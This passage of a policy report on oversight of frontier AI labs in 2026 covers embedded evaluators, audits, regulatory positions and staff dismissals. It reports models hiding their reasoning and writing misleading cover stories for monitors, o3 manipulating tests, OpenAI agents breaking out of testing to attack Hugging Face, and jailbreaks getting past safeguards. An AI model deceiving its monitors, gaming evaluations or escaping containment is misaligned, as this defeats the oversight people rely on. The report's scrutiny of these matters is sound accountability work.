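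The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

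Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A laboratory needs to keep some things secret, even from a friendly evaluator. But OpenAI's policy on disclosures to evaluators was weak even before the dismissals. By its own description, the policy protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws, and METR is not one of them. Staff who work with evaluators now have to guess how much they can safely say, and the researchers say the dismissals have already made people speak less freely than before. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, without revealing anything about the three.

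### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to find out how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

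The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that staff said Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Independent researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing staff messages, internal code and customers' chats, and that OpenAI at first disregarded them. According to an AI-generated summary on the Straits Times website, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

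OpenAI's own investigation supports the employees on the main point. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The two employees' warning changed nothing at the time, but after the attack OpenAI adopted monitoring rules close to what they seem to have wanted.

Better monitoring would have helped only if someone had been willing to interrupt a test. The on-call staff let a test continue after the June alert, and the executives' reply to the emails suggests that they were also reluctant to interrupt tests.

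AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that other employees had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They thought foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. The report came out three weeks after federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

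OpenAI told the reporters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". Its better answer to the complaint was that its model weights and much of its most sensitive work are outside the shared code. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026, the month after the attack and well over three years after the first warnings.

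### Staff who think the newest models are unsafe to release

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and even whether to train new ones.

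Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story like this. But they were anonymous, some worked outside the companies, and she describes them only as familiar with the debates, so we can't tell how many were worried employees. The article quotes no internal test results. One version of its headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstates the reporting, since some insiders told her they thought the problem was fixable. The claims about hidden reasoning are easier to believe because OpenAI's chief scientist had already written publicly that monitoring was becoming less reliable.

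Neither company denied the report. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. The Hugging Face attack showed that Anthropic is right about internal models.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause on releases and its training delay. The article can't have caused the training delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills. The employees' arguments may well have contributed to both decisions, but Amodei did not credit them, and no public record connects them to either decision. At OpenAI, the new requirements could slow a release even if no one decides to withhold a particular model.

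Several employees, speaking anonymously, told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and said they feared those executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written under his own name in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, but he was quoting an essay by his chief executive that made a similar point, and it is much easier for employees to be candid when their chief executive agrees. If the laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves, employees who disagree with their chief executives will be among the very few people able to report what those models do.

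## What can outsiders see and check?

Until recently, outsiders could check on a laboratory mainly by reading its documents or, if the company chose them as testers, by spending some time with a new model before its release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on rather different terms.

### Four levels of scrutiny

| Level | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
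|---|---|---|
| Reading what a company publishes | Vague promises, gaps, contradictions between documents | Anything the company leaves out or gets wrong |
| Testing a model before release | Dangerous abilities, and ways past the safeguards | Behaviour during training and internal use |
| Auditing compliance with a framework | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the rules are good enough |
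| Working inside the company | Training records, monitoring, how staff respond to alerts | Whatever lies outside the agreed access |

The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 is a good test of these levels. Nobody could have read about it before OpenAI disclosed it. Testing the finished model would not have helped either, because the problem arose much earlier in development, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers. An auditor might well have passed OpenAI, which later wrote that its own framework did not reach far enough.

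An outsider with an employee's access could have heard about the board in May, when one OpenAI team noticed it. They would still have had to understand why it mattered, which took OpenAI's own incident leaders weeks.

### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute ranks it first for risk assessment partly because it works with many different testers. For GPT-5, outside groups examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and break into computers. Some tested it without its safeguards, and several could read its raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes.

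Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to criticise its methods. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups could have repeated that experiment, but outsiders reviewed the plan and the results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

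The contracts for this work favour OpenAI. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI's standard terms also treat all output from unreleased models as confidential. If OpenAI withheld a model because of a tester's findings, the tester would need its permission to explain why.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some testers decline the payment. METR relies on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company, though it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models.

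Time is another constraint. In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A hurried test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

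Elon Musk has proposed that the leading companies, including three or four in China, test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the expertise, but they also stand to gain from one another's delays, and few companies would want a competitor to see an unreleased model.

### Government institutes

The UK tests models through AISI, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both got access through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the American institute that allowed it to test major models before and after release.

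The two institutes published joint results on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. They reported that publicly known tricks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, so they could evidently publish findings a developer would rather not see published. But they usually show developers their findings first, and they hold back commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker. They also decline to certify any model as safe.

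Government testers can examine models more freely when the weights are public. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to sell, so it had no reason to go easy on a Chinese developer. AISI's decision to report how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in its tests is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic is one of AISI's partners.

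### Auditing without agreed standards

Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

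An auditor can establish whether Anthropic published an analysis within 30 days, as its policy requires, but has no agreed standard for the harder question of whether the analysis makes a strong argument. The simple promises are still worth checking. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the company regularly searches old transcripts for break-ins it missed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, told Rubio-Licht that companies should have to fix the deficiencies that evaluators find, and that someone must be responsible for hearing about failures. Otherwise, she expects audits to be "a checkbox exercise".

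### METR at Anthropic

METR's access to the laboratories grew for about a year before it began working inside one. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR read drafts with and without redactions and received further evidence on request. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

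On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like access". They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

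Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude. Both get less access and narrower rights to publish than METR. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company recently affected by a failed safeguard.

The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

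Inside access clearly revealed more than the public report did. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of AI progress, so readers of the public report would have wanted to know how close the company thought it was.

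Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee therefore has to trust METR much as it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic, though METR has less reason to mislead it.

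#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

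METR doesn't seem to be acting like a captured evaluator so far. It published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report five days after Anthropic announced the new access. Gyges's last objection is much harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR also has no power to delay a release.

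If a lab withdrew METR's access, outsiders would notice and the lab would be embarrassed. The bigger danger is probably that METR would soften a finding to keep its access. A second evaluator with the same access would make this easier to detect.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November provide less. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory and one of the four assessors, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

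| Assessor | What it examines | People and time | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk across the company | Six people, continuing | None | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | – | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | – | None | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
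| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | – | – | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo will test: that training doesn't reward subversion, that strong tests can't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it is studying. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than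 $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, so the company can ask an assessor to delay publication as well as to make redactions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. These terms are an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required the company's written approval before anything could be published.

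Conversations with staff are more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

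Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But an employee who wants to report a problem must now expect the company to learn about the conversation. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the reason was how he communicated with METR.

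A bigger gap in Transluce's terms is that it may publish results only on models that the public can use, though it will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would have kept it from publishing results on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI decides that its strongest future models are too dangerous to sell, Transluce could not publish its findings about them either.

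The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. This is useful because it gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's own staff and gives the assessors a way to reach someone with authority. METR's staff at Anthropic see more but have no comparable body to appeal to unless Anthropic's board or trust chooses to listen.

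OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report the refusals. The two pilots with published dates end automatically, so OpenAI doesn't have to cancel them to stop the assessors' work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme deserves some credit, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and that it plainly doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

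### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Assessors who started work this autumn cannot say whether companies kept earlier promises. The most thorough attempt to check the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

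OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Amazon and Meta got 66.7% each, Nvidia got 50% and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Of the 16 companies, eleven, including Meta, scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and two met one. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, so the average must be 17%, which Wang and colleagues give in one place, rather than the 22.9% they give in another. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4%.

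Some of the high scores mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, but half the companies passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. Other commitments were so loosely worded that Wang and colleagues awarded a point for almost any constructive step.

The study relied on companies' own publications, so it measures disclosure more than conduct. A company could score zero for guarding its weights well without saying so, or full marks for publishing a policy it ignores. Secrecy about security is sometimes sensible, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights without obvious harm, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The White House never asked companies to report back, so outsiders had to work out from blog posts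 what the companies had done.

### Late frameworks and missing system cards

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the French summit in February 2025. xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models that it was not yet developing. The company promised a final version within three months, by May, but did not publish it until August. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline altogether, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the commitments.

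Companies have a less consistent record on system cards, and the best-known case is Google's public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without one on 25 March 2025. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card that had little on dangerous capabilities and no mention of the company's own safety framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI.

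Google's defence depended on a loophole in its 2023 promise, which covered every significant new public release but set no date for the reports. Calling a model experimental makes little difference to the risk if anyone can use it.

Other companies had similar lapses that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That position was consistent with the 2023 text, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, also without a card. An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but the company didn't publish a card until August.

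The leading companies' reporting has since improved. Google published a model card and a separate report on its framework's thresholds when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI's system card for Astra contains enough detail for outsiders to dispute its conclusions. The law now requires some of these reports, so the companies deserve less credit for the recent ones.

In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. This was the best domain for each of the top three companies. None of the domain's ten indicators measures whether system cards arrive on time, so a company could do well here and still publish its safety tests late. Five indicators concern voluntary commitments and surveys, and only two concern technical documents: the standing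 instructions a company gives its model and its description of how the model should behave.

### Are secrecy and security good reasons to limit access?

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is convincing for descriptions of how to bypass a biological weapons filter and for details of how a company protects its model weights. Neither reason justifies keeping ordinary internal messages from a vetted evaluator who is using a company laptop.

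Evaluators can be a security weakness. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It has also had strict secrecy rules for some time. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

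That compares well with the loose internal secrecy that OpenAI employees have complained about. Having evaluators work on the company's premises, using its equipment, also removes much of the risk. Security is therefore a good reason to vet six outsiders and control their computers, but not to keep the evidence from them.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic's redactions are meant to avoid speeding up its rivals, and people worried about a race have reason to want that too. But the evidence that would help a rival most is often the evidence that shows how fast a laboratory is moving, so redacting it leaves the public less able to see the danger as it grows. Publishing that evidence, as Cotra prefers, would sometimes make the race worse.

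Anthropic could avoid most of this conflict by showing the redacted evidence to a second group that had no part in METR's assessment, such as AISI, which already works with Anthropic and handles secrets about unreleased models. AISI could tell the parliamentary committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, without revealing anything a competitor could use.

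## How do laboratories respond when governments seek oversight?

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the evidence behind METR's findings, and Anthropic politely refused. Companies respond in more varied ways to lawmakers who propose binding rules. Almost every leading company says it favours some kind of regulation, but saying so carries little risk while Congress is deadlocked and the president opposes new laws. A company's position on a particular bill and its leaders' election spending are better evidence of what it wants.

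### Positions on particular bills

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences where necessary. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill close to passing California's legislature that would have required safety precautions for the largest models but no licence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation, drive engineers out of the state and interfere in a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, and that Congress had not acted.

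In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve developers of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. It is reasonable to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, especially on subjects such as biological weapons, where federal agencies have most of the expertise. But OpenAI's proposal would have removed binding state rules without creating a binding national one.

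Anthropic's support for SB 1047 was lukewarm. The company first asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain. Musk said California should "probably" pass it. Google and Meta opposed the bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

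*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' own policy statements, and many of the current positions in the table below come from those statements. All three 2026 federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model, so the last row shows where each company stands on that power. A dash means that a company seems to have said little in public about that measure.

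| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Cautious support once amended | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
| California's SB 53 (law since 2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | No endorsement; wanted compliance with EU or federal arrangements to count | No endorsement | Called it a positive step after it passed | – |
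| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Critical at first, later supportive | Supportive after the governor signed it | – | – | – |
| Federal pre-emption (a federal law that overrides state laws) | Only if the federal law is at least as strong | Wanted it in 2025; now treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard | Wanted it in 2025; no explicit position now | Lobbied for it in 2025 | – |
| Government power to block a model (2026 federal bills) | In favour | Has not said | Prefers that developers certify themselves | Rejects review before release | – |

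In mid-2025, Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing for the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in The New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Anthropic has the most consistent record of supporting regulation, but it was slower to back New York's RAISE Act than it now suggests. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. But in June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark criticised RAISE as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes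 that brought it close to SB 53, which Anthropic had already endorsed.

The laboratories divided slightly differently over European rules. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, despite its poor grades for safety.

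### Money and elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

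Meta set up its own super PACs, and by February 2026 it was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On those figures, the groups opposed to strict state laws had at least eight times as much money as Anthropic gave the other side, though much of it came from investors rather than laboratories.

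Brockman donated in his own name, and OpenAI did not donate. But he signed the White House accord for OpenAI and, in November 2026, co-wrote the company's memo asking for limits on superintelligence. Someone can consistently oppose state laws and favour industry-wide limits, but his call for limits is harder to reconcile with funding a campaign against Bores, one of very few legislators anywhere who had got a frontier AI safety law passed.

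### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring. The groups included the Future of Life Institute, a small watchdog called The Midas Project, and Encode, a tiny advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53.

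That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and for documents about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

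Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing who funded it, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation is partly plausible. Musk owns a competitor and gave the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars in its early years, so OpenAI had some reason to ask whether he was funding other critics. But The Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit, and documents about SB 53 could matter to the case only if OpenAI suspected Musk of also funding the campaign for the bill. A group with a handful of staff also has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might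 be risking his career by saying so.

### The 2026 proposals

Until 2026 even Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei said in June that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Mythos's hacking ability had since convinced him that transparency was not enough. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

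In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. His second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law to make them do so. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO).

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it binds its author to | What it leaves undefined |
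|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Compulsory outside testing of the largest models for four risks; government power to block them | Nothing about models; Anthropic intends to spend money promoting its proposals | The size of model covered; how much risk is "unacceptable" |
| Google's FARO plan | Developers certify a "significantly more capable" model before release; annual audits | Nothing until FARO exists | How much more capable a model has to be |
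| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside every laboratory; coordination between democratic countries, then with authoritarian ones | Evaluators inside Anthropic | How fast is too fast |
| Amodei, November | A law covering risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing | Nothing permanent; Anthropic has taken several first steps, which it hopes to formalise | When Anthropic will formalise them |
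| OpenAI, November | Shared limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people; proof of safeguards before each new threshold | Never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | The limits, the thresholds and who would judge the proof |

The four risks in the June essay are cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei wanted the government's power to block a model limited to these risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The suspension of Fable 5 the same month showed that the government could already stop a model even though these protections were not in place.

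Amodei's September essay rests on two developments: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This belief gave him a strong reason to act before Congress did, but he committed Anthropic to take only the first of the essay's three steps, the evaluators, on its own. He said that the second step needed coordination across the industry, some of which would raise legal problems, and that the third needed other governments.

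The third step has made some progress. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump did not seem keen to go further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked reporters a few days later, reasoning that America was ahead.

#### How smart is too smart?

The firmest statement in these documents is in OpenAI's memo, where Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant that people lost control of the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a particular model would cause people to lose control, and it presumably would not build a model that it thought would do so, even without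 this commitment.

The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026) writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the memo refers to a measure called perplexity as a standard for tracking progress. He calls the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is appealing as the basis for a limit because anyone with access to a model can calculate it. But OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, and Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models, which nobody would have called superintelligent, were already better than people at predicting the next word.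 Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model learns later, when it practises hacking or research by reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have a more refined version in mind, but a laboratory could keep to a limit on ordinary perplexity while its agents became much more dangerous.

Downes is a little too harsh, because a limit that can be raised still applies until it is. His objection holds for now, since OpenAI has proposed no figure. OpenAI had already made a similar general promise in *Our principles*, where it says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". It does not say there what would start such a period either.

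#### Google and Meta

Google's statements on 30 November were milder. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis also said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", and companies seem unlikely to object to either position.

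Meta disagrees more openly. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff to help examine them. That is earlier than most outside testers see a model, and it could reveal problems that testing the finished model would miss. However, officials who found something alarming would have no power to hold the model back.

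### The White House accord

Zuckerberg's essay did not mention outside audits, but on 29 September he signed an accord that requires them. Trump also signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a request that companies that train and deploy frontier models set up "four layers of controls and audits".

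| Layer | What the company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | The level of danger that requires action |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run |
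| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | What the auditor may see and publish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can block a release |

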